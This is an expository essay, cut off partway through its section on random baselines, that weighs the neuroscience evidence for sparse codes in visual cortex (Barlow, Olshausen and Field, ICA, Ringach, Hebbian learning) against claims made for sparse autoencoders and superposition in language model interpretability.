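# Testing for sparse codes: what the study of visual cortex implies for claims about language models

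## The sparse coding hypothesis and how it reached language models

Sparse coding means representing each input as a weighted sum of a few elements chosen from a large dictionary. The sparse coding hypothesis about the brain is that each sight or sound strongly activates only a few neurons in a large population, with a different few for each stimulus. Neuroscientists have tested the hypothesis mostly in primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive visual input. Since about 2022, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained AI systems, have applied the same mathematics to language models. Some argue that a language model similarly represents a piece of text as a sum of a few features, each with a single meaning, drawn from a very large set.

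Neuroscientists began studying sparse codes roughly sixty years before language model researchers did. In that time, they have learned which kinds of evidence for a sparse code hold up and which are weaker than they first seemed. Most of these kinds of evidence now have a counterpart in work on language models.

### Barlow and the economy of impulses

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, called impulses or spikes, that travel along a nerve fibre. A neuron in V1 fires only when the right pattern of light falls on the right part of the retina, and physiologists call that pattern the neuron's receptive field. For the V1 neurons called simple cells, this pattern is usually a small edge or bar at a particular angle. A cell that fires strongly for a vertical edge just left of the centre of gaze may stay silent for a horizontal edge in the same place.

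Why the visual system should break up a scene like this is part of an older question. The Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow put it in general form when he asked what the relay stations between the sense organs and the brain are for. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) considered three answers and gave most of the space to the idea that relays recode incoming messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. In information theory, redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. Neuroscientists now call the general idea efficient coding.

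Barlow made the idea concrete with some admittedly crude assumptions. In any short interval a fibre either carries an impulse or does not, and the number of fibres is fixed, so a relay can only reduce the average number of impulses. It does this by giving the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses. With two input fibres and two output fibres, there are four possible inputs (neither fibre fires, one does, the other does, both do), four possible outputs, and 24 ways to pair them without losing information. The pairings that use the fewest impulses on average assign none to the most common input and two to the rarest. Barlow noticed that if both input fibres fire only occasionally, and fibre B almost never fires without fibre A, then one of the output fibres ends up signalling that only one of A and B fired, a property of the input that nobody would find by studying either fibre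 alone.

Barlow then went well beyond the idea of saving impulses and speculated that, at the highest level, very few neurons, or even a single one, might represent everything an animal senses at a given moment. He compared this to a skilled writer, who can evoke a complicated scene at about four words a second from a vocabulary of some ten thousand. With a vocabulary of a million cells and ten impulses a second, each cell would fire about once a day. By 1972 this speculation had become one of the five "dogmas" he proposed in *Single Units and Sensation*: the sensory system aims for as complete a representation as possible with the fewest active neurons.

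In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew part of the original argument, concluding that he had put far too much weight on compression. About two million fibres run from the human eyes to the brain, but V1 alone has about a billion neurons, so capacity increases along the pathway and redundancy has to increase with it. He had hoped that extremely low firing rates in cortex would save the compression argument, but recordings from unanaesthetized animals showed higher rates than earlier recordings had. A fully compressed code would also make learning harder. It keeps many neurons active at once, so every neuron that responds to a given event also responds to many others, which makes it difficult for an animal to learn how often that event happens. In one simple model, reliably counting how often each of R different inputs occurred took about R elements, while log₂ R would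 be enough to tell the inputs apart. For a thousand inputs, that is about a thousand elements instead of ten. The case for sparse codes therefore came to rest on low overlap between patterns, which helps learning, and much less on economy.

### What a sparse code would be good for

*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) places sparse codes between two extremes. In a local code, each item has its own neuron, so 100 neurons can represent 100 items. In a dense code, about half the neurons are active at any time, in any combination, and 100 on-off neurons can take about 10³⁰ states. A sparse code with exactly five of the 100 neurons active still allows about 75 million combinations, and these overlap far less than the patterns in a dense code.

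Sparse codes can help memory by reducing the overlap between patterns. An associative memory stores pairs of patterns by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together, so patterns that share many active neurons interfere with one another. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, accepted this advantage for some networks and used simple formal models to ask how far it holds in general. Sparse codes are also easier to read out. A cortical neuron receives input from a tiny fraction of the others, and a weighted sum of those inputs is more likely to be enough to pick out what matters when the code is sparse. Sparse codes use less energy too, because they need fewer impulses. Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, list all three advantages and add that a sparse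 code makes the structure in natural signals explicit.

That last benefit requires similar items to have overlapping patterns, which sparseness does not guarantee. Foldiak and Endres point out that a code could assign sparse patterns to items at random. A tiger and a leopard might then share no active neurons, and learning to run from one would not teach an animal to run from the other.

These are all reasons why evolution might have favoured a sparse code, but they are not evidence that V1 uses one. Some also apply to language models better than others. For instance, a unit at zero saves no electricity in an ordinary language model, because the hardware usually does the multiplication anyway.

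### The Olshausen and Field objective

Efficient coding was a principle without a recipe. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), supplied one. They wanted to explain three properties of simple cells: each responds to a small region, prefers one angle, and picks out structure at one scale, fine or coarse. They began by writing a small patch of an image, I(x,y), as a weighted sum of patterns:

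$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The patterns φᵢ, which they called basis functions, make up the dictionary and stay the same for every image. The coefficients aᵢ are the code, and they change from one image to the next. Learning consists of making the following cost as small as possible:

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

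The squared bracket is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the real patch and the rebuilt one, summed over all pixels. If this were the only term, any dictionary that could rebuild the images would do equally well. The sum over S is the penalty on activity. Olshausen and Field tried the absolute value |x|, log(1+x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results. All three penalize activity less when it is concentrated in one coefficient than when it is spread over several. With the absolute value, the coefficients (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, while (0.71, 0.71), which has the same sum of squares, has a penalty of about 1.4. The constant σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a sparser code.

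The procedure alternates between searching for the coefficients that minimize the objective for each patch, with the dictionary held fixed, and adjusting the dictionary slightly after many patches to lower the average value of the objective. The dictionary started out random, and the input was 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The paper became famous because the learned patterns looked like the small oriented edges that simple cells prefer, even though the objective doesn't refer to edges.

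The dictionary can be overcomplete, meaning that it has more elements than the input has dimensions. If it had only as many independent elements as dimensions, exactly one set of coefficients would reproduce a given input, whereas an overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many. The penalty determines which set is used. Suppose the input has two dimensions and the dictionary has three arrows of length 1, one horizontal, one vertical and one diagonal. Adding the horizontal and vertical arrows reaches the point (1, 1) with coefficients whose absolute values sum to 2. The diagonal arrow alone reaches it with a coefficient of 1.41, so the penalty favors the diagonal. The horizontal arrow's coefficient stays at zero even though the arrow overlaps with the input quite a lot, because the diagonal already accounts for the part they share. This kind of competition is called explaining away.

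In an overcomplete sparse code, a unit's response depends on which other units are available, so it is not a simple linear function of the image. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) suggested that this might account for the mild nonlinearities of real simple cells. V1 has around 500 neurons for every fibre that leaves the eyes, so it at least has enough neurons for an overcomplete code.

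### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers came to the same mathematics while working on a different problem. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. At every layer, the token is represented by a long list of numbers called activations. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of one simple computing unit, called a neuron by analogy with the brain. The obvious way to understand such a model would be to find out what each neuron responds to.

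Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A monosemantic unit responds to only one meaning.

A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature here is a property that researchers take the model to represent, such as "this text is in Arabic script". A direction is a fixed pattern across all the units, which the network can add more or less strongly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out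 that the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network can still work when its directions overlap slightly, it can store far more than n features.

Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off between storing more features and keeping them distinct in a tiny artificial network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present, each of its two neighbours appears to be present at about 31 percent strength. The other two come out negative, and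 the network's final step sets them to zero. The remaining errors would do too much damage if the features often occurred together. Rare features seldom do, so the network makes less error overall by representing all five with some noise than by representing only two cleanly.

In Barlow's efficient coding, the activity of the neurons is sparse, whereas in superposition the features are sparse. Because each feature is present on few inputs, the network can pack the features into units that may be active nearly all the time. Someone recording from the neurons of a language model in superposition could therefore find activity that looks about as dense as possible.

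Superposition is still a hypothesis about real language models. In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues stress that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### The sparse autoencoder

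If superposition is right, then recovering the features is a sparse coding problem, with activation vectors in place of image patches. Researchers had tried this on language before anyone spoke of superposition in language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists applications of sparse coding to word vectors from the 2010s and to BERT, an early transformer model, in 2021. The method became popular after the toy models of 2022. In the autumn of 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) and the paper by Bricken and colleagues, which appeared within a few weeks of each other, applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. By mid-2024 others had scaled them up to models with billions of parameters. Other methods have followed, but most of the claims that need testing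 originate in this work from 2023 and 2024.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, called latents. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation vector x into latent activations fᵢ, and a decoder adds up one direction dᵢ for each latent:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i \qquad\qquad \hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

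Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and bₑ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which is how a latent comes to be off. Training minimizes

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

averaged over a great many activation vectors, eight billion in this case. The language model had 512 neurons in the layer under study, and the dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072. Bricken and colleagues call the latents "features". It is safer to keep the words apart, because a latent is only an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one.

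Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on an input, low. They penalize the sum of the activations instead because a count gives no useful gradient. Lowering a latent from 0.5 to 0.4, for instance, doesn't change the count. Training could reduce this penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix those directions at length 1. The penalty also lowers the activations of latents that should be strongly active. Some newer designs avoid this by setting the sparsity directly. A Top-k SAE, for example, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

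Side by side, the two methods look like this:

| | Sparse coding of images (1996) | Standard sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Patch of a photograph | Activation vector from a language model |
| Dictionary | Basis functions φᵢ | Decoder directions dᵢ |
| Code | Coefficients aᵢ, positive or negative | Latent activations fᵢ, zero or positive |
| Error term | Squared difference | Squared difference |
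| Penalty | Absolute value, log(1+x²) or −exp(−x²) | Absolute value |
| How the code is found | A fresh search for every input | One pass through a trained encoder |

The objectives are nearly the same, and the substantive difference between the methods is in the bottom row. A fresh search for every input takes a lot of compute at the scale of a language model. Bricken and colleagues also avoided it because a powerful search might find features that the language model itself cannot access. An encoder takes less compute, but *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that it limits what an SAE can find. A ReLU latent is on everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and off on the other, so it cannot isolate a concept that no flat boundary separates from the rest.

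### Recorded neurons and trained latents

The biggest difference between the two fields, which their equations don't show, is where the sparse code is supposed to be. In V1, the neurons that experimenters record from are themselves supposed to be the code. Experimenters count a cell's impulses while the animal views pictures, and they may or may not find sparse firing, since nobody trained the cortex to be sparse. In a language model, a second network computes the code, and researchers trained that network to be sparse. A low L0 therefore mostly reflects the sparsity penalty, and in a Top-k SAE the researcher sets L0 directly. The results that remain uncertain in advance are how faithful the reconstruction is at that level of sparsity and what the latents turn out to be.

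Like an SAE's latents, the coefficients in Olshausen and Field's model are sparse by construction. The model had a bearing on biology because it could be compared with real simple cells, which physiologists had been measuring for decades. Nobody has an independent recording of a language model's features to compare with an SAE's latents. The closest substitute is probably a latent's effect on the language model's output, which Bricken and colleagues rely on as a check because SAE training never uses it.

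### Three claims

Talk of a "sparse code" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

1. *The data can be described sparsely.* There is some dictionary in which a few elements rebuild each input well. This is a claim about images or text, and Olshausen and Field's conjecture that natural images have sparse structure is an example.
2. *The network's activity is sparse in some set of units or directions.* On any one input, few of them are active.
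3. *The network computes with those units.* Later stages read them, and changing one changes what happens downstream in a way that fits its supposed meaning.

A scene can have a sparse description without producing sparse activity in the sensor that records it. In a digital camera, almost every pixel holds a value above zero, even though the scene may well have a sparse description in terms of edges. Sparse activity also doesn't guarantee sparse computation. If few neurons in a patch of cortex fired at a time, but the next area responded only to the total number of impulses, it would make no difference which neurons had fired.

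In V1, experimenters can test the claim about activity directly, because the units are given in advance. For language models, the words "or directions" make the claim much looser. Foldiak and Endres note that an invertible linear transformation can greatly change how sparse a code is without affecting how well a linear readout can extract the same information. Someone who chooses directions by optimizing for sparsity will find more of it than someone who has to use the neurons as given. A good sparse reconstruction of activations also doesn't show where the sparsity came from. Text itself has a lot of sparse structure (most passages contain no Arabic and no DNA sequences), and a network that merely passed its input along would pass that structure to any SAE. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, an SAE's latents could reflect the training data alone and have no relevance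 to how the network functions. They also leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Sparse is not the same as monosemantic

Researchers train SAEs in the hope that a sparse code will also be readable, but these are separate properties. Sparseness depends on how many units are active at once, or how often a given unit is active, while readability depends on whether each unit is monosemantic, meaning that it has the same meaning whenever it is active.

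Bricken and colleagues found sparse units with mixed meanings when they tried to build language models without superposition. They even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, the sparsest a working code can be, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and the text contains four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. This argument depends on the cross-entropy loss that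 language models train on. SAEs train on squared error, which need not favour mixed meanings in this way, although their latents may still have them.

Conversely, a nerve fibre can have a single meaning without being sparsely active. Barlow remarked in 1961 that controlling the pupil seems to require information about the average amount of light entering the eye. A fibre whose firing rate tracked that average would have one clear meaning, but it would be active all day, and a penalty on activity would count against it throughout.

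## Do the predicted receptive fields match those measured in visual cortex?

The best-known evidence that V1 uses a sparse code is the resemblance between the patterns that Olshausen and Field's model learned and the receptive fields of simple cells. Many people took this as a sign that V1 follows the same principle, although the comparison doesn't measure how many neurons are active. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the match is and how many other models match just as well.

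### Edges from photographs

By 1996 several groups had trained learning algorithms on natural images, hoping to get simple-cell receptive fields, but none had obtained a full set that was localized, oriented and selective for scale. One standard method, principal component analysis, finds orthogonal patterns that account for as much of the variance in the images as possible. On photographs, these patterns spread across the whole image patch, and most resemble no known receptive field in cortex. Olshausen and Field pointed out that the principal components look the same even when the phases of the images are scrambled, which destroys their edges but keeps their mix of coarse and fine detail. This happens because the method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which do not capture lines.

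They first tried the algorithm on artificial images assembled from known parts. It recovered these parts whether they were single pixels, gratings (regular stripes across the whole patch), or small, overlapping striped patches. So the algorithm does not learn edges regardless of its input. They then trained 192 basis functions on photographs, with about 400,000 image presentations, and the great majority of the functions had all three properties.

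Two averages supported the visual resemblance. The learned functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. (Bandwidth is the range of stripe widths to which a filter responds well, and an octave is a doubling.) The functions were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Olshausen and Field called these values "reasonably similar", which seems fair for a first attempt. But both properties vary across a population of neurons, and the averages give little information about that variation.

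### Comparing whole distributions

In 1998, van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared the predicted and measured distributions in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They found their filters with independent component analysis (ICA), a close relative of sparse coding. ICA treats every image as a mixture of elementary patterns whose strengths vary independently, and looks for filters that recover those strengths. Their version searched for filters whose outputs had a distribution as far as possible from a bell curve. On natural images, it found filters whose output is near zero most of the time and occasionally large.

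They compared the neurons' receptive fields with the units' filters, the patterns to which the units respond best, because a receptive field corresponds to a filter. A unit's filter generally differs from the pattern the unit adds to the reconstructed image, just as a latent's encoder direction can differ from its decoder direction in an SAE.

The 4,212 photographs came from woods, open landscapes and towns, and the data on macaque simple cells came from papers published in the 1980s. The learned filters matched the cells in bandwidth, sharpness of tuning for orientation, length, and ratio of length to width, in the sense that a statistical test found no significant difference (p-values from about 0.18 to 0.68). The test was rather lenient, because van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the variation between sets of pictures as the margin of error. Filters learned from a reedy waterside differed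 a good deal from filters learned inside a wood, so a modest discrepancy between model and monkey could have passed unnoticed. They also had to rescale the model's lengths to fit the monkey's, because a camera pixel has no fixed equivalent in the visual system, so they could test only the shape of the length distribution.

The ICA filters did not match simple cells on a fifth property, peak spatial frequency, which is the fineness of the stripes a cell responds to best. Simple cells vary widely in this property, but the filters clustered near the finest stripes that the pixel grid allowed (p < 0.001). Shifting the filters' distribution along the frequency scale could not fix the mismatch, because the distribution was too narrow. Of several possible remedies, including time was considered the most likely to work. In a preliminary analysis of video, filters for coarse patterns were abundant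 and were associated with faster motion.

### Ringach's plot of shapes

The next test concerned the two-dimensional shape of each receptive field. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, showed anaesthetized macaques a long sequence of gratings with random orientations, spacings and positions, and correlated them with each cell's impulses. Adding up the gratings, each weighted by its correlation, gives an estimate of the receptive field. Even tiny eye movements would have blurred the estimates, so Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements, which left 70 simple cells.

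A Gabor function, which is a wave that fades out away from its centre, described most of these receptive fields well:

$$h(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f x+\phi)$$

Here x runs across the stripes and y runs along them. The frequency f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle, σₓ and σᵧ set how far the receptive field extends in each direction, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Two products summarize the shape:

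$$n_x=\sigma_x f \qquad\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f$$

Both nₓ and nᵧ measure the receptive field's size relative to the width of its stripes. A cell with σₓ = 0.1 degrees and f = 4 cycles per degree has an nₓ of 0.4, and so does a cell whose receptive field is twice as big with stripes twice as wide. The plot of nₓ against nᵧ therefore doesn't show a receptive field's position, absolute size or orientation.

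Suppose the wave peaks at the centre of the receptive field. If nₓ is 0.1, the field almost fades out before the wave first reaches zero, leaving a single blob. If nₓ is 0.5, the central band has a band of the opposite sign on each side, each about 60 percent as strong as the central one. Increasing nᵧ makes all the bands longer.

The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve, from cells with blob-like receptive fields near the origin to cells with several long bands. Ringach added ICA filters from van Hateren's group and sparse coding receptive fields supplied by Olshausen to the same plot. The ICA filters clustered to the right of the real cells because they had too many bands. The sparse coding fields were more scattered, but the vast majority were also too far to the right. Neither model produced many blobs, although they are common in monkey V1.

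The sparse coding fields did match those of sharply tuned real cells in one respect, as both tended to have a bright band next to a dark one rather than a symmetrical arrangement. Ringach did not find this very surprising, because subtracting neighbouring points in a photograph from each other is an easy way to get a sparse output.

Ringach also thought it premature to reject the theories. The predicted shapes depend on how researchers filter the images beforehand, which images they choose, which algorithm they run and whether the images move, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. That's a reasonable defence of sparse coding for a bad match, but the same choices could also explain a good one.

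### A repair after the fact

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, suspected that the sparsity penalty caused the mismatch with measured receptive fields. The penalties that Olshausen and Field had tried are "soft", meaning they limit how activity is distributed but don't directly limit how many units are active. With the absolute-value penalty, ten units at 0.1 receive the same total penalty as one unit at 1. Rehn and Sommer used a "hard" penalty that counts the active units, which penalizes the ten weak units ten times as much as the strong one. Finding the best set of active units under this penalty is a very difficult search problem, so they used a network to find an approximate solution.

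With three units for every input dimension, the new network learned blobs, ordinary edge detectors and fields with many bands. The spread of these fields on the shape plot was close to that of 146 monkey cells, again from Ringach. A soft sparse coding model of the same size did not learn the blobs, as before. Rehn and Sommer attribute the difference to the hard penalty selecting far fewer units for each patch, so that a small, tightly selected sample of patches shapes each receptive field.

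Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) got a similar result with SAILnet, a more biologically realistic network described in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*. Its units fired discrete impulses, and each connection changed using only information available at that connection. Each unit adjusted its threshold to keep its average firing rate near a low target. Units that tended to fire together came to inhibit each other, and connections from the image followed a version of Hebb's rule, strengthening when both ends were active. The network had 1,536 units, six times the number of pixels in a patch, and an average patch triggered only about 75 impulses across the network.

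SAILnet's receptive fields covered the whole region of the shape plot that the monkey cells occupied, which is easier than matching how densely the cells fill each part of it. The plot showed only 116 of the 250 monkey receptive fields in the dataset, because the Gabor fit did not converge for the rest.

Both models came after Ringach's data, so it's debatable how much they confirm. Rehn and Sommer tried sparsity settings across several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose receptive fields looked most like the monkey's. They write that their model "accurately predicts" the distribution of shapes, but "fits" would be a better word. However, they tuned the soft model in the same way, and it still didn't match the data. Adjusting one number can't make a model match every possible distribution, and their spot checks suggested that fine-tuning it made little difference. I therefore count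 this as decent evidence that hard sparseness fits better than soft sparseness, at least with their images and network size. It is much weaker evidence that V1 is sparse, because both models they compared are sparse.

There may also be other ways to fix the mismatch. Zylberberg and colleagues mention a different sparse coding algorithm that learns the same variety of shapes when it has four times as many units as there are pixels, although nobody had quantitatively compared those shapes with monkey data. So the number of units might matter as much as the kind of penalty.

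A stronger test would use a consequence of the model that wasn't used to choose it. The hard penalty has at least one such consequence. In Rehn and Sommer's model, switching on a unit with activity a lowers the reconstruction term by at most a²/2 and always adds a fixed penalty θ, so any unit whose activity would be below √(2θ) stays off. This threshold is about 0.79 at the setting they chose. A histogram of activity should therefore have a tall peak at zero, then a gap, then the active responses. Experimenters could look for this gap in V1, though the randomness of real firing would blur it.

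Likewise, if researchers choose an SAE's sparsity because it gives the most readable latents, they can't use that readability as independent evidence for that level of sparsity.

### Five algorithms with the same successes and failures

Even a perfect match would not favor sparse coding over other methods that matched equally well. In 2011 Saxe, Bhand and colleagues compared five methods in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*: sparse coding, ICA, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a kind of probabilistic network), a sparse autoencoder and K-means. K-means is a simple clustering method that was not designed as a theory of vision. It keeps a list of prototype patches, assigns every training patch to the nearest prototype, and then moves each prototype to the average of the patches assigned to it.

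All five algorithms learned localized filters, and for V1 all five repeated the pattern from 1998. The filters broadly matched the monkey data on bandwidth, orientation tuning, length and aspect ratio, but not on peak spatial frequency. None of the algorithms produced the blobs, and none was decisively better than the others.

The team trained about 60,000 models and reported the best-fitting settings, so they worried about overfitting. They were also modelling hearing and touch, so they took the settings that worked best for one sense and tried them on the other two. The fits got slightly worse, but the same properties still fitted well or badly.

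Saxe and colleagues think the algorithms agree because they all learn sparse representations that preserve information about the input. K-means is an extreme case, since it represents each patch with a single prototype. If they are right, the receptive fields support a whole family of theories without favouring any one of them. Olshausen and Field had already remarked in 1996 that a number of algorithms based on similar principles could probably arrive at results like theirs. It remained unclear whether these theories needed sparse activity at all.

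### Why almost any nonlinear Hebbian rule works

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, concluded that it doesn't. Their argument begins with a single neuron. It receives an image patch x through connection weights w, and it fires at a rate y = g(w·x), where g is the curve that relates a neuron's input to its firing rate. In Hebbian learning, the change in each connection depends on the activity at its two ends. If the dependence on the neuron's own firing is some function h, then

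$$\Delta w \;\propto\; x\,h\big(g(w\cdot x)\big) \;=\; x\,f(w\cdot x)$$

Learning depends only on the combined function f, so a neuron with a threshold and a simple learning rule can learn the same thing as a linear neuron with a more complicated rule.

Sparse coding with one unit turns out to be a case of this. Its cost is

$$E=\tfrac12\lVert x-wy\rVert^2+\lambda S(y)$$

with w fixed at length 1 and y not allowed to be negative. For a given patch, the best active y satisfies y + λS′(y) = w·x. With the absolute-value penalty, S′ is 1, so y equals w·x − λ, or zero if that is negative. The sparsity penalty has become a firing threshold. The next step is to adjust w to reduce the error, which gives

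$$\Delta w \;\propto\; (x-wy)\,y \;=\; xy-wy^2$$

The second term changes only the length of w, which the model holds fixed. That leaves x·g(w·x), which is Hebbian learning by a neuron with a threshold. ICA reaches the same form with linear neurons and a nonlinear learning rule instead.

Such a rule gradually moves w towards weights that maximize the average of F(w·x), where F is the function whose slope is f. Researchers usually "whiten" the images first, removing the correlations between pixels so that every filter of length 1 has the same output variance. The average of F(w·x) can then differ between these filters only because their output distributions have different shapes.

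If f(u) = u³, then F(u) = u⁴/4. When a filter's output follows a bell curve with variance 1, the average of F is 0.75. When the output has the same variance but follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails, the average is 1.5. A small oriented filter applied to photographs has this kind of long-tailed output, because most patches have no edge at exactly the filter's position and angle and a few have a strong one. The rule therefore produces an oriented filter. If f is linear, F is u²/2 and both averages are 0.5, so the rule does not favor oriented filters.

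Brito and Gerstner turned the difference between the two averages into a "selectivity index". A function with a positive index should produce edge filters, and one with a negative index should produce the filters with the shortest tails, which on photographs look like random noise. Reversing the sign of f reverses the index, so roughly half of all possible functions should produce edge filters. They tested ten functions, five of them from common models. Seven produced localized, oriented filters, and the same seven with their signs reversed produced random patterns. The three exceptions were the linear function and two symmetric ones.

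The filters require sparse structure in the photographs. A single neuron is enough to produce them, so they don't require an overcomplete dictionary or sparse activity across a population, and the learning rule does not restrict how often the neuron fires. Of the three claims in the previous section, oriented filters are good evidence that images can be described sparsely, but they provide very little evidence about whether V1's activity is sparse.

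A filter's long-tailed output over many images is a form of sparseness, as a defender of sparse coding could point out. But the long tails come from the photographs, and a linear neuron with such a filter could still give small, nonzero responses to almost every image. Brito and Gerstner also note that sparse coding and ICA models are sometimes only marginally better than simpler models on the quantities they are meant to optimize.

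Having a population of neurons does affect the variety of receptive fields. When Brito and Gerstner simulated 50 or 1,000 neurons that inhibited one another, the receptive fields spread out over different positions, orientations and shapes. Network size and image preprocessing affected the shapes more than the choice of f did. For example, the filter that Olshausen and Field used in 1996 only partly whitens the images. With it, small networks learned patterns that stretched across the patch, much like principal components, while a network of 1,000 neurons learned more local ones.

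Rehn and Sommer gave their hard and soft models the same images and the same number of units, so the difference between the models is probably real. But how closely either one matches the receptive fields measured in monkeys could still depend on the preprocessing and the size of the network, which makes the argument about blobs harder to settle. Researchers who find interpretable latents in an SAE have a similar problem, and random baselines are one way to address it.

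### Predicting responses to new images

Another approach is to predict how a recorded neuron will respond to pictures that played no part in fitting the model. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, did this for neurons in the upper layers of V1 in two awake macaques. The pictures were up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns, including bars, curves, corners and crosses. In their main comparison, each model passed a picture through a first layer of small filters and combined the outputs to predict one neuron's response. The models differed mainly in where the filters came from:

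| First-layer filters | Average correlation with responses to new patterns, monkey A |
|---|---|
| Gabor filters | 0.377 |
| Gabor filters plus centre-surround filters | 0.395 |
| Nine filters learned from the neuron's own responses | 0.448 |
| 24 sparse coding filters learned from photographs | 0.453 |

The sparse coding filters included corners and curves as well as edges. They clearly did better than the Gabor filters and about as well as filters learned from the neuron itself, with half as many parameters to fit. In monkey A, their advantage over the Gabor filters was larger for neurons that preferred complex shapes to any simple bar or edge (0.408 against 0.319) than for the other neurons (0.424 against 0.389).

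I find this more convincing than a resemblance between shapes, because the sparse coding algorithm learned its filters without neural data. Wu and colleagues removed noisy and redundant filters by hand, but random selections from the remaining 35 performed almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.445.

Even so, the experiment tests which features V1 uses, not whether only a few neurons are active at once. The models add up filter outputs with weights fitted to each neuron, and each filter's output does not depend on the others. If V1 used the same features with many neurons active at once, these models might predict its responses equally well. A correlation of 0.45 also means that the models explain only about a fifth of the variance in the responses, although some of the rest is noise in the recordings.

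Olshausen, who invented the sparse coding model with Field, gave a talk in 2004 titled *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* to accompany their book chapter. He stressed how much about V1 remained unexplained and argued that admitting this makes room for new theories. The title implies that neuroscientists understood about 15 percent of what V1 does. The receptive-field comparisons also cover only part of V1. Ringach's 70 cells were all simple cells, and his analysis excluded cells whose receptive-field stripes shifted noticeably during the response, many of which were selective for the direction of motion.

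## Comparing learned features with random baselines

Sparse coding, ICA and many simpler learning rules produce oriented filters from photographs, but this doesn't show how much the orientation contributes to the code. One way to find out is to replace the learned filters with random ones, keep everything else the same, and measure how much worse the code gets. If random filters do nearly as well, a good score is little evidence that the learned ones matter.

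### Oriented filters against random filters

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) ran this comparison for ICA in *Natural Image Coding in V1*. Earlier estimates had differed widely. One group had argued that photographs contain too little structure beyond pairwise correlations to have shaped the receptive fields in V1, while another had reported that ICA beat principal component analysis by more than 100 percent on colour photographs. Eichhorn and colleagues cut the second group's photographs of natural scenes around Bristol into patches of 7 by 7 pixels.

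Their baseline relies on a property of whitening. Any code of the following form removes all pairwise correlations from a patch x:

$$y = R\,\Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}x$$

Here Uᵀ rewrites the patch in terms of its principal components, and Λ^(−1/2) rescales them to equal variance. R can be any rotation, because rotating data that has the same variance in every direction leaves the outputs y uncorrelated. ICA picks the rotation that makes the outputs as independent as possible. For the baseline, Eichhorn and colleagues picked R at random, which gives filters with no recognizable shape. The two codes differ only in the rotation, so any difference in their scores is due to the shapes of the filters.

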